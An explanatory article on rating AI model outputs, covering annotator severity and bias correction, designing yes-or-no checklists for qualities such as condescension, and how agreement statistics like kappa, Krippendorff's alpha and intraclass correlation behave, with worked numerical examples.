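# Rating AI model outputs against written criteria, and correcting annotator bias with small samples

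## What happens when people rate model outputs, and where does error enter?

In human evaluation of AI output, people called annotators read, watch or listen to what a model has produced and score it for a quality such as coherence, tone or harmfulness. Writers on examinations call them "raters", a term that also appears in the names of several statistical methods. A criterion is one written statement of what the annotator judges. A checklist is a set of criteria with yes-or-no answers, and a rubric is a set of criteria with described score levels or weights.

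Few of these qualities have an answer key, so a score depends partly on how harsh or generous the annotator is. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, traces this worry to an 1890 paper by Francis Edgeworth on the "element of chance" in competitive examinations. Researchers in educational measurement have since developed ways to deal with it. In one, several people score the same small set of items, and an analyst uses the overlap to estimate how harsh each person is and adjust the scores accordingly. Most work applying these methods to AI systems dates from 2025 and 2026.

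### From one output to a conclusion

OpenAI once hired people to score summaries of news articles. An annotator reads a model's summary and rates how coherent it is on its own, from 1 to 7. The rubric describes only three levels: a 1 is impossible to understand, a 4 has mistakes or confusing phrasing that make it a bit hard to understand, and a 7 is perfectly clear. An annotator who finds the summary readable but clumsy might give it a 5, but has to decide what a 5 means because the rubric doesn't define it. An analyst then averages that 5 with the model's other scores, compares the result with another model's average, and concludes that one of them writes more coherent summaries.

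Error can enter at any of these steps. Two annotators may understand "coherent" differently, or agree on what it means but disagree about how much clumsiness should lower the score by a point. Eckes describes scoring as something people actively construct, drawing on their professional experience and their own reading of the scale. Averaging the scores can add further error, because the same annotators may not have rated both models.

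Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, list the places where developers use such data: fine-tuning a model, collecting preferences for reinforcement learning, training and aligning automated judges (language models that rate outputs in place of people), and labelling outputs for quality. Human scores also serve as the check on an automated judge. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), human raters scored 54 submissions per task with the same rubrics as the judge. The judge's average was 0.33 points above theirs for work produced with GPT models and 0.15 above for work produced with Claude models. Is the judge lenient, or were the humans strict? The averages cannot settle that. The 0.18-point difference between the two gaps is easier to interpret, provided the same people scored both groups, because their strictness then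 affects both gaps equally. (It fell short of statistical significance, at p = 0.07.)

### The parts of a score

A simple equation separates the annotator from the output:

**score = overall mean + output quality − annotator severity + residual noise**

The overall mean is the average score across all outputs and annotators. Output quality is how far this output lies above or below the average output. Severity is how much lower an annotator scores than others do on the same outputs, on average, so a lenient annotator has negative severity. Residual noise is the variation left after accounting for quality and severity. It can come from a lapse of attention, a phrase the annotator happened to like, or rounding a vague impression to a whole number. The 5 above might break down as 4.8 + 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2. The summary was 0.9 points better than average, the annotator usually scores half a point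 low, and noise lowered this score by another 0.2.

Severity in this equation is relative to the other annotators. If every annotator in the pool is harsh, the harshness goes into the overall mean and each individual's severity can still be zero. To detect this shared harshness, an analyst needs an outside reference rating, such as an expert's score. Eckes's definition allows severity to be measured against either a group of raters or benchmark ratings.

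Researchers write the equation in several forms. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use one from the many-facet Rasch model, which models the odds of choosing one score level over the level below it and adds a term for the difficulty of each criterion. They apply it to 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had labelled for hate speech. Higher scores on their scale mean more hateful, so a "severe" annotator, who scores low, is slow to call a comment hateful and would be called lenient in ordinary speech. When a criterion concerns harm, it helps to check which way the scale runs.

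### Why more ratings do not remove severity

Rating error includes noise, which varies from one rating to the next with no consistent direction, and bias, which shifts ratings the same way every time. Averaging reduces noise because the highs and lows cancel. If the residual noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise in the average of n independent ratings has a standard deviation of 1/√n points, which is 0.2 after 25 ratings and 0.1 after 100. But if one annotator with a severity of 0.5 gave all the ratings, the average would still be biased half a point low, however many ratings there were.

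Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, also found that having language models grade student essays repeatedly made each model's score more stable but did not remove its bias.

Averaging over more annotators reduces the error from severity. If annotators' severities have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a project has 16 randomly drawn annotators each score every output, the severity left in their average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√16, or about 0.13. So severity, which biases any one person's scores, behaves like noise across a large, randomly drawn panel. Most projects can't afford 16 opinions on each output.

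### Two equal models, two averages

Suppose two models are equally good, and an average annotator would give each a mean of 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Two annotators score the outputs, a strict one with a severity of 0.6 and a lenient one with a severity of −0.6. Each model has 500 outputs, each rated once, but the work is split unevenly, perhaps because the models came up for review in different months.

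| | Outputs scored by the strict annotator | Outputs scored by the lenient annotator | True mean | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 100 | 5.0 | 4.64 |
| Model B | 100 | 400 | 5.0 | 5.36 |

For model A, the average severity is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36, which lowers its average score by that amount. Model B's average rises by the same amount, so the models appear to be 0.72 points apart. If individual scores scatter by about 1 point, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.06, and an ordinary significance test would show a gap of more than eleven standard errors. The test would correctly detect a difference between the average scores, but that would not be evidence of a difference between the models.

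*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews that a company ran with an AI agent, scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May. A second then joined and took roughly half of each batch, and he scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first on the same batches. He scored 112 of the 260 recordings (43 per cent) in the batch of 10 August, so his arrival alone lowered that batch's average by 0.43 × 0.79 = 0.34 standard deviations. Between 9 May and 10 August the agent's adjusted score rose by 0.48 standard deviations, but the raw average rose by only 0.13. The raw trend was flat over the whole period, and anyone reading it would have thought the agent had stopped improving.

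The first reviewer's scores alone also rose, so the improvement does not depend on the adjustment. The agent may not have caused all of the improvement, because the mix of job candidates changed over the same months.

If both people had scored every output, severity would have dropped out of the comparison, because a strict annotator takes the same amount off each model. *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) used this design. Three Bangla speakers each rated every emoji summary that eight models produced for 290 sentences, judging how well it captured the sentence's emotion. The annotators' mean scores on a five-point scale were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Differences between annotators explained 22.1 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between models explained 0.7 per cent. The differences in severity could not favour any model, but dropping a single annotator still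 changed the winner in two cases out of three. The annotators preferred different models, and subtracting a constant from each person's scores does not correct for that.

### Errors that one number per annotator misses

The equation gives each annotator a single severity for all outputs, criteria and days, but real annotators depart from this in several ways.

Raters can be strict on some criteria and lenient on others. The second reviewer in Zhang and Esposito's study scored 1.40 standard deviations below his colleague on latency, which required judging how long a pause is too long, but only 0.13 below her on conversation structure. Yet he flagged fewer critical failures than she did. A single severity estimate for him would have been wrong on nearly every criterion.

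Centrality is a tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. If three outputs deserve a 2, a 4 and a 6, an annotator with this tendency might give them a 3, a 4 and a 5. The average is still right, so the annotator's severity is zero, but the gap between the best and worst outputs is halved. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that this compression can hide real differences between systems.

Halo occurs when one general impression affects the scores on several criteria. An annotator who enjoys a fluent, friendly answer may give it high marks for accuracy even though it contains an invented date. Halo is hard to prove because good answers are often good in several respects. Sunkavalli therefore counts as halo only the correlation between sub-scores that true quality doesn't explain. Even this measure varied between analyses of the same human essay scorers, with halo values between 0.00 and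 0.26 in one and between 0.36 and 0.59 in another.

Drift is change over time in how an annotator applies the same criteria. Someone who marks down every grammatical slip in the first week may hardly notice them by the sixth, and the model then seems to have improved. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) treats drift as a standing problem in scoring open-ended answers. Zhang and Esposito could check whether their two reviewers drifted relative to each other by comparing their scores batch by batch. The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, always in the same direction, so treating it as constant was a fair approximation over several months but a poor one for any single batch. If both reviewers had become more lenient together, the scores would have looked the same as if the agent had improved.

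In the simple equation, all of this falls into the residual noise. The name "noise" is slightly misleading, because part of the residual is systematic and averaging will not cancel it.

### Hired pools and examination scorers

Most of what statisticians know about severity comes from large examinations, where testing organisations spend heavily to keep it small. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes the routine at ETS, the American testing organisation. Scorers train on sample answers, sometimes for days. They must pass a qualifying test at the start of every shift, and anyone who fails twice may not score that shift. An experienced leader supervises a team of six to ten and rescores a sample of each member's work. The organisation also mixes in answers that experts have already scored, without telling the scorers which ones they are. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response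 Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021) describes one programme in which about one answer in twenty was of this kind. Scorers who do badly are retrained or lose the work, and the organisation can cancel their scores and have others rescore the answers.

AI developers often recruit raters from crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or through annotation companies that bring in subject experts for short projects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that these pools may be smaller, less well trained and less motivated. One harsh scorer shifts the average much more in a pool of five than in a pool of hundreds.

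The available figures loosely fit this picture. In each of the four sets of school essays that Sunkavalli used, the two trained human scorers' overall averages differed by only 0.7 to 1.0 per cent of the score range. They disagreed by much more on single essays, but in both directions, so the differences largely cancelled. Sadab and Sakhawat's most and least generous annotators were 1.49 points apart, or 37 per cent of the range. But their task, judging whether an emoji suits a sentence, is much vaguer than grading an essay against a detailed guide, so the larger gap can't be attributed entirely to the annotators. None of these studies had both kinds of scorer rate the same outputs.

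Training does not guarantee agreement either. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes analysed a German language examination in which 18 trained and monitored specialists scored essays by 307 candidates on levels numbered 2 to 5. After adjustment for the essays each specialist received, the strictest averaged 3.00 and the most lenient 4.23, so a candidate's result could differ by a whole level depending on who rated the essay.

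## How is a checklist for a subjective quality written?

A checklist replaces a word that people apply differently, such as "condescending", with questions about what a reply contains. These clearer criteria can prevent some of the disagreement between annotators, while statistical correction adjusts for their severity after they have given their scores.

### From a definition to five questions

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot talks down to people. Its one-line definition might be that a reply is condescending if it treats the user as less knowledgeable or less capable than their messages suggest. Annotators can then check the reply against the user's messages. The definition excludes replies that are simple because the user asked for a simple answer. Rudeness alone doesn't count, nor does correcting a mistake, since a reply can do either without talking down to anyone.

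The next step is to split the definition into things an annotator can observe separately. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this for automated judges. People first divide a quality into narrower parts, such as formatting, grammar, completeness and readability for fluency. They then write yes-or-no questions for each part, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. A language model adds variations on these questions and filters out those that overlap or stray from the definition. Lee and colleagues had people choose the parts because language models tended to mix up qualities, such as coherence and fluency.

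A checklist for condescension could divide it into different ways of talking down to someone and turn each into a question with a rule for borderline cases. The examples here are replies to a man who says he has baked bread for years and asks why his rye loaf came out gummy.

| Question | Example of a yes | Borderline case that counts as a no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply explain something the user has already shown they know? | "Bread contains flour, water and yeast." | A reminder shorter than a sentence, such as "since rye is low in gluten" |
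| Does it call the question or the task easy or obvious? | "It's really quite simple." | "Just" meaning "only", as in "it needs just an hour" |
| Does it praise the user for something ordinary? | "Well done for letting the dough rise!" | A stock opening such as "Good question" |
| Does it assume, without evidence, that the user lacks ability or experience? | "This often confuses beginners like you." | Asking how much experience the user has |
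| Does it challenge a choice the user didn't ask about? | "Why not try an easier white loaf?" | A warning about a safety risk |

Annotators also need to see whole replies. A reply that passes, with all five questions answered no, might read: "Rye can turn gummy if you cut it too soon. Leave the next loaf for a day first." A reply that fails, with three answered yes, might read: "Bread contains flour, water and yeast, and this often confuses beginners like you. It's really quite simple: leave the loaf for a day before you cut it." Both give the same advice, which helps annotators see that they are judging tone separately from helpfulness.

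Some of the borderline rules are arbitrary. "Good question" irritates some people, so another developer might count it as condescending. Annotators will probably agree more if they all follow one rule, but their scores will then reflect the rule-writer's idea of condescension.

Some parts of a quality remain hard to judge even after it is split into separate questions. Agreement coefficients are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the hate speech data that Sachdeva and Boudol analysed, people answered ten questions about each comment, and their agreement ranged from 0.81 on respect to 0.54 on status. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) divided a chatbot's emotional support into soothing, reframing and endorsing. Two experts agreed well on soothing (0.80) but much less on endorsing (0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64). Separate questions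 at least show where annotators disagree. In the condescension checklist, they may well disagree most on the question about assumed inexperience, because they have to infer an assumption from the wording.

### Combining the answers

The simplest score is the share of yes answers. Lee and colleagues word their questions so that yes always means better, and a text with 15 yes answers out of 20 scores 0.75. In the condescension checklist, a yes marks a fault, so a higher score is worse. The failing reply about rye scores 3/5, or 0.6.

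Scoring a reply by a plain share of its checklist answers can make it look better than it is when the conversation is short. If the user's only message doesn't show what they know, the reply cannot explain something they have "already shown they know", so the answer to that question must be no. Adding a "not applicable" answer and leaving those questions out of the total prevents this.

Equal weighting also treats "It's really quite simple" as just as bad as calling an experienced baker a beginner. Unequal weights can separate the two. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), which tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, gives each criterion a weight of 1, 2 or 3. If the question about assumed inexperience had a weight of 3 and the other four a weight of 1, the total would be 7. A reply whose only fault was "quite simple" would score 1/7, or 0.14, and one whose only fault was "beginners like you" would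 score 3/7, or 0.43. With equal weights, both would score 0.20. Checklists in medical exams have moved in the same direction. According to *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, by Homer, Fuller and colleagues, they began as plain yes-or-no lists and now often group items or concentrate on key features, which can carry different weights.

Weights are easy to get wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, checked the weights in expert-written rubrics against a panel's view of which criteria were essential. They measured that view with a ratio from personnel psychology:

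**content validity ratio = (number who call the criterion essential − N/2) / (N/2)**

Here N is the number of panel members. If four out of five call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6, and if only one does, it is −0.6. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the comparison was possible, the criteria with higher ratios tended to have lower weights. But GPT-5.5 played all five expert roles on the panel, so the result shows that the rubric writers and a language model disagreed, not which of them was right.

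Aich and colleagues also calculated the score of a response that fails one criterion the panel thought essential and meets all the others. With positive weights, the score is 1 minus the failed criterion's share of the total weight, so failing one of five equally weighted criteria leaves 0.8. The worst case in each rubric is failing the essential criterion with the least weight, and the score in that case averaged 0.95, a loss of only 5 per cent.

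A developer can prevent this with a rule that one failure decides the rating, whatever the other answers are. The strictest version would call a reply condescending if any answer is yes. The chance of a false flag then grows with the number of questions. If an annotator wrongly answers yes 5 per cent of the time on each of five questions, independently, a faultless reply has a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent chance of being flagged. With 25 questions, the chance is 72 per cent.

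For the condescension checklist, a reasonable compromise is to report the unweighted share of yes answers and separately flag any reply that gets a yes for assumed inexperience. The developer doesn't yet have the data to estimate better weights.

### Yes-or-no questions, described levels and overall ratings

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) includes OpenAI's instructions for rating summaries on seven-point scales, an alternative to yes-or-no questions. For accuracy, a 1 means the summary is completely wrong or made up, a 4 means it makes at least one substantial claim that the original post contradicts or doesn't mention, and a 7 means nothing in it is incorrect or misleading. A summary with any unsupported claim, even one wrong date among ten correct statements, can score at most 5.

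The cap adds a yes-or-no check to the scale. If the annotator finds any unsupported claim, the summary cannot receive either of the top two scores. This makes 6 an odd score, presumably meant for a summary that says nothing false but leaves a slightly misleading impression. OpenAI referred annotators who were confused about it to a list of frequently asked questions. The cap does not apply to the separate score for overall quality, where annotators decide for themselves how to weigh accuracy against everything else.

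OpenAI's researchers wrote these instructions after rating a few summaries themselves to see what was confusing, then tested them on a few annotators before bringing in a larger group. Even so, the scales did not produce close agreement. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish examined the scores that 15 annotators gave to summaries of news articles. Most annotators made little use of the lower levels and tended to give 7s, especially for accuracy and coherence. Where at least two people had rated the same summary, agreement was 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the low figures to the crowding of scores at the top, which leaves few real differences for annotators to agree on. The cap applies to accuracy but not to coherence, which may explain part of the gap, but factual errors may also be easier to agree on than confusing phrasing.

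Yes-or-no questions don't record how strongly a reply shows a quality, as a scale with described levels does. On a scale, an annotator can distinguish one slightly patronising phrase from a reply that lectures the user throughout. On the condescension checklist, a reply that explains one thing the user knows gets the same single yes as a reply that explains six. Lee and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in longer texts, where the first half may be good and the second half poor.

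Yes-or-no questions also take time. For a test with human annotators, Lee and colleagues used about 25 questions for each of four qualities. Each person had to give roughly 2,000 answers to score 20 summaries, or 100 per summary, while a conventional form requires only four scores. But the answers show which faults lowered the score. One chatbot reply in their study got a yes on seven of eight questions about naturalness, and the single no showed that one of its sentences was off topic.

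A scale needs fewer judgements than a checklist, but someone has to choose the number of levels. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on three different scales, and their scores matched those of language models best on a scale from 0 to 5. This result is useful when people are checking an automated judge, but it doesn't show that people rate most accurately on that scale.

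A single overall rating is the quickest format, and it can reflect faults that the author of a checklist didn't think of. When OpenAI asked people to compare two summaries, it listed six qualities in rough order of importance and warned that "none of these dimensions are simple yes/no matters", leaving annotators to learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback. But an overall rating doesn't include the reason for the score. If one annotator rates a reply 2 for condescension and another rates it 5, the numbers don't show whether they noticed different things or disagreed about how bad the same thing was.

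Raters sometimes agree more on an overall score than on scores for separate aspects. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, analysed 140 English essays that 80 trained raters had each scored overall and on ten aspects. Agreement was 0.297 on the overall score and between 0.172 and 0.278 on the aspects, with the lowest figure for how involved the writer seemed. Agreement was higher among the 12 most consistent raters, but it was still higher on the overall score (0.579) than on the aspects (0.409 to 0.542). The raters scored each aspect from 0 to 10 and had no yes-or-no questions, so the study did not test checklists, but it suggests that dividing a vague quality into narrower ones can leave those vague too.

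### Common defects

Aich and colleagues also listed nine ways a rubric can fail, based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. Most apply equally to checklists.

A bundled criterion combines several requirements. In one example, a summary earns ten points for being "clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging". An annotator who finds a summary accurate but dull has no consistent way to score it. "Is the reply respectful and free of needless explanation?" has the same problem. Splitting it into two questions fixes this.

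A question with an unexplained vague word, such as "Is the tone appropriate?", leaves each annotator to decide what the word means. Examples, thresholds and decision rules all help to clarify it. For a professional email declining a meeting, Aich and colleagues replace a general demand for professionalism with checks that the email includes a greeting, a sign-off and an alternative time, and contains no insulting language.

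Some criteria are clear but can't be checked with the information provided. For a set of 30 invoices, "Totals are correct" is a clear criterion, but an annotator without the correct totals can't apply it reliably. The condescension checklist avoids this problem by asking whether a reply explains something the user "has already shown they know", rather than something the user knows, because annotators can see only what the user has written.

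A missing criterion is harder to notice than a flawed one, because every question on the list may be sound. If a task calls for a 200-word email with a subject line but the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling, an email with no subject line can get full marks. The condescension checklist also has a gap, since a reply that calls the baker "sweetie" but is otherwise fine would get five noes.

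Other defects in a checklist distort the score. Asking both whether a reply is patronising and whether it talks down to the user counts one fault twice. Marking down every reply that defines a term is too rigid, because some users ask for definitions. A ban on the word "simply" would be easy to game, since a developer could train a model to avoid the word without making it less condescending.

Automatic checks for these defects can mislead. When Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, merging pairs of criteria raised the average relevance score, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task even though it is harder to apply. They also asked Claude Opus 4.8 which of eight defects, if any, each of 540 rubrics had. It was right 56.7 per cent of the time, but it recognised only 18 per cent of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a developer who used it to proofread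 a checklist would get many false alarms.

### Do checklists work better than overall ratings?

Most of the favourable evidence concerns automated judges. Lee and colleagues had 12 language models score summaries and chatbot replies, using either a checklist or an established method called G-Eval, in which the model gives a single score for each quality. On the summaries, agreement among the models was 0.48 with the checklist and 0.09 with G-Eval. The checklist improved correlation with human scores more for some models than for others. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.50, but GPT-4 Turbo's rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.

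*OpenBioRQ* reports a similar jump in correlation between automated judges, from 0.35 to 0.82, when they switched from scoring a few abstract qualities to using a fixed checklist for each question. Human experts have not yet scored the same answers, so the judges could be agreeing on the wrong scores.

There is less evidence for human annotators. Three people used Lee and colleagues' checklist to judge the relevance of 100 summaries, and their agreement was 0.53. Lee and colleagues cite about 0.7 for the people who originally rated that collection on ordinary scales. The groups differed in more than rating format, so the lower figure does not show that the checklist reduced agreement, but it gives no sign of an improvement either.

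Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, ran a broader test with mixed results. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways and gave them to eight automated judges. The judges either picked the better response in each of 885 pairs or scored each of 250 responses from 1 to 5. Each judge worked with no checklist, with a checklist every time, or with one only where its repeated judgements had been inconsistent.

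Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist when judges chose between two responses, but in none of the 48 when they scored single responses. Going without a checklist was the worst option for six of the eight judges in the paired task, but neither the best nor the worst for any of them in the scoring task.

Furuhashi and colleagues then removed checklist items one at a time. Among checklists that had pulled a judge's scores away from the human ones, removing an item improved the match in about 40 per cent of cases, although usually only slightly. The researchers considered over 85 per cent of a sample of these items usable, and 77 per cent of the usable ones overlapped with criteria that people had written for the same tasks. Removing usable items may have helped because people don't follow their own criteria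 when they give an overall score. The three experts in the scoring task also disagreed with one another. Their ratings correlated at only 0.353 on the easier set of tasks and 0.519 on the harder one, so no checklist could match the human scores closely.

Medical schools have argued about the same choice for much longer. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations and perform a short task at each while an examiner scores them. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) argued against checklists in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. One possible reason is that a checklist gives credit for thoroughness, while an experienced doctor may need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis.

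In 2019 Wood and Pugh pointed out that this belief rested mainly on a study of two psychiatry stations. The two compared checklists with rating scales at 27 stations taken by doctors in their first to fourth years of specialist training. At 13 stations both kinds of score rose equally with training. Only one station showed the pattern critics of checklists would predict, in which ratings rose but checklist scores stayed flat.

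*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found a checklist clearly worse than a scale of clinical competence. Twelve raters assessed 144 residents, and 8 raters later rescored videos of 22 of them. Reliability between raters was 0.30 for whether residents carried out the checklist steps correctly, 0.39 for whether they did so in time, and 0.49 for the competence scale. The checklist scores were barely related to the other measures. Their correlation with an overall performance rating was only 0.19, compared with 0.85 for the competence scale. The competence scale and the overall rating were both related to residents' results on a knowledge test, but the checklist was not.

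By contrast, *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found that a checklist was more reliable than an overall rating for assessing 45 physicians performing heart scans, though both separated beginners from experts. The checklist items used a five-point scale, so the result is better evidence for breaking a task into parts than for using yes-or-no answers. The overall rating was quicker, so examiners could recover some of the lost reliability by assessing more cases with more raters.

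None of these experiments measured condescension, and their results differ on which kind of score is better, so the developer has reason to collect both. Adding one overall rating to five yes-or-no questions takes little extra work. If annotators answer no to all five questions but still rate a reply as highly condescending, the checklist is probably missing a question, as it was for "sweetie".

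## What do agreement statistics show, and what do they miss?

Before relying on a checklist such as the one for condescension, a developer can have two annotators judge the same replies and measure how well they agree. Several statistics measure agreement, and they can give very different values for the same data. Some fall when one annotator is stricter than the other, while others don't change.

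### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. Suppose Ana and Ben each read 100 chatbot replies and mark whether each one calls the user's task easy.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Ana: no | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies, or 90 per cent. But two people who answered by tossing coins would agree on about half, so some of this agreement could be luck. Cohen's kappa allows for that:

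**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator gives each answer. Ana and Ben each say yes half the time, so if their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of replies and both would say no to another 25 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative kappa means less agreement than chance would produce.

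Kappa suits yes-or-no answers and other categories with no natural order. Researchers often report correlations alongside it. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are equal for yes-or-no answers, so reporting all three gives no more information than reporting one.

Kappa also barely reflects differences in severity between annotators. Suppose that in all ten disagreements Ana had said yes and Ben no. Ana would then have flagged 55 replies and Ben 45, but kappa would be 0.802, slightly higher than before. It would be the same if Ben had said yes and Ana no. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the full two-by-two table, because its totals show who says yes more often.

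### Why kappa falls when one label is rare

Now suppose few replies call the task easy. Ana and Ben still agree on 90 out of 100, but both say yes to 5 and both say no to 85. Each also says yes to 5 replies where the other says no, so each says yes to 10 in total. Chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

The drop is partly justified. In the first table, Ana and Ben agreed on 45 of the 55 replies that either of them flagged. Now they agree on only 5 of 15, so the developer has much less reason to trust a flag. But when a label is very rare, kappa can depend on a handful of answers. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three experts labelled a sample of 200 trials. On one question, they agreed 99.0 per cent of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.17. One label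 accounted for 99.3 per cent of the answers. The sample had too few cases of the other label to test the experts, so the low kappa doesn't show that they were careless.

Some researchers switch to Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. With two labels, AC1 uses 2p(1 − p) for chance agreement, where p is the average share of yes answers. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that this value can never exceed 0.5. For Ana and Ben's second set of answers, chance agreement is 0.18, so AC1 is 0.88.

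AC1 can rise even when an annotator stops reading the replies, although its value here looks more reasonable than kappa's 0.44. If Ben answers no to everything and Ana still flags 10 replies, they still agree on 90. Kappa falls to 0, but AC1 rises to 0.89, so a developer who relied on AC1 would rate Ben's work slightly higher than before.

Calculating agreement separately for each answer avoids the problem. Agreement on yes is twice the number of shared yes answers divided by the total number of yes answers from both raters. While Ben was reading, agreement was 10/20 = 0.50 on yes and 170/180 = 0.94 on no. Agreement on yes was 0 afterwards. Health measurement experts on the panel for *COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies* suggested reporting these figures along with the totals. Only 56 per cent of the panel backed kappa as the preferred statistic for unordered categories.

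### Statistics for scores on a scale

On a seven-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a 5 and a 6 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 and a 7. Weighted kappa gives larger differences a larger penalty:

**weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)**

Weighted kappa suits two annotators who use ordered levels. Linear weights penalize a four-point disagreement 4 times as much as a one-point disagreement, and quadratic weights, which square the difference, penalize it 16 times as much.

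Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

**alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

It works with any number of annotators and allows for missing ratings, so it suits crowdsourced projects where each person scores only some outputs. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, counted every mismatch equally for yes-or-no answers but took the order of the levels into account for three- and five-point scales.

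Alpha, like kappa, falls when nearly all scores are the same. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had three trained annotators rate 5,364 model outputs. All three gave the same score for conciseness 88 per cent of the time, but alpha was only 0.15. For helpfulness, they agreed 68 per cent of the time and alpha was 0.47. Conciseness ratings therefore look more reliable than helpfulness ratings by percent agreement, but less reliable by alpha. The comparison is slightly uneven because helpfulness had seven levels and conciseness five, and exact matches are harder with more levels.

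The intraclass correlation treats scores as numbers and suits projects in which every annotator rates the same outputs. It compares how much output quality, severity and residual noise each vary. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out two forms of it for single ratings:

**consistency = quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)**

**absolute agreement = quality variance / (quality variance + severity variance + noise variance)**

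The only difference is the severity variance. An analyst estimates both forms from three quantities called mean squares. For n outputs and k annotators, Q is k times the variance of the outputs' average scores, S is n times the variance of the annotators' average scores, and E is the mean square of what remains:

**consistency = (Q − E) / (Q + (k − 1)E)**

**absolute agreement = (Q − E) / (Q + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(S − E))**

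### When one annotator always scores two points lower

Ana, Ben and a third annotator, Chloe, each rate five replies for helpfulness from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Ben scores every reply two points below Ana. Chloe's average is the same as Ana's, but she ranks the replies differently. For Ana and Ben, Q is 5, S is 10 and E is 0, so consistency is 5/5 = 1 and absolute agreement is 5/(5 + 0.4 × 10) = 0.56. The other statistics come from the same scores.

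| Statistic | Ana and Ben | Ana and Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 20% |
| Kappa | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Weighted kappa (quadratic) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Pearson's correlation does not reflect Ben's severity because the calculation subtracts each annotator's own average. Ana's 7 and Ben's 5 both become +2. Spearman's correlation, which depends only on how each annotator ranks the replies, is also 1. If the scale were long enough for Ben to score every reply four points lower, neither correlation would change.

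The first five statistics in the table are all below 1 for Ana and Ben, but none of them shows that this is because Ben scores every output two points lower than Ana. Weighted kappa and absolute agreement have the same values for Ana and Chloe as for Ana and Ben, even though Chloe isn't severe. The difference between Ben and Chloe matters because adding two points to each of Ben's scores would make them identical to Ana's, but adding a constant to Chloe's scores wouldn't make them match.

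Comparing the two forms of the intraclass correlation, consistency and absolute agreement, distinguishes the two cases. For Ben, consistency is far higher than absolute agreement, which Liljequist and colleagues treat as a sign of systematic differences between annotators. For Chloe, the two are close. Her absolute agreement is slightly higher, which can happen by chance with so few replies. No coefficient shows which annotator is stricter, but the annotators' averages, 5 and 3, do.

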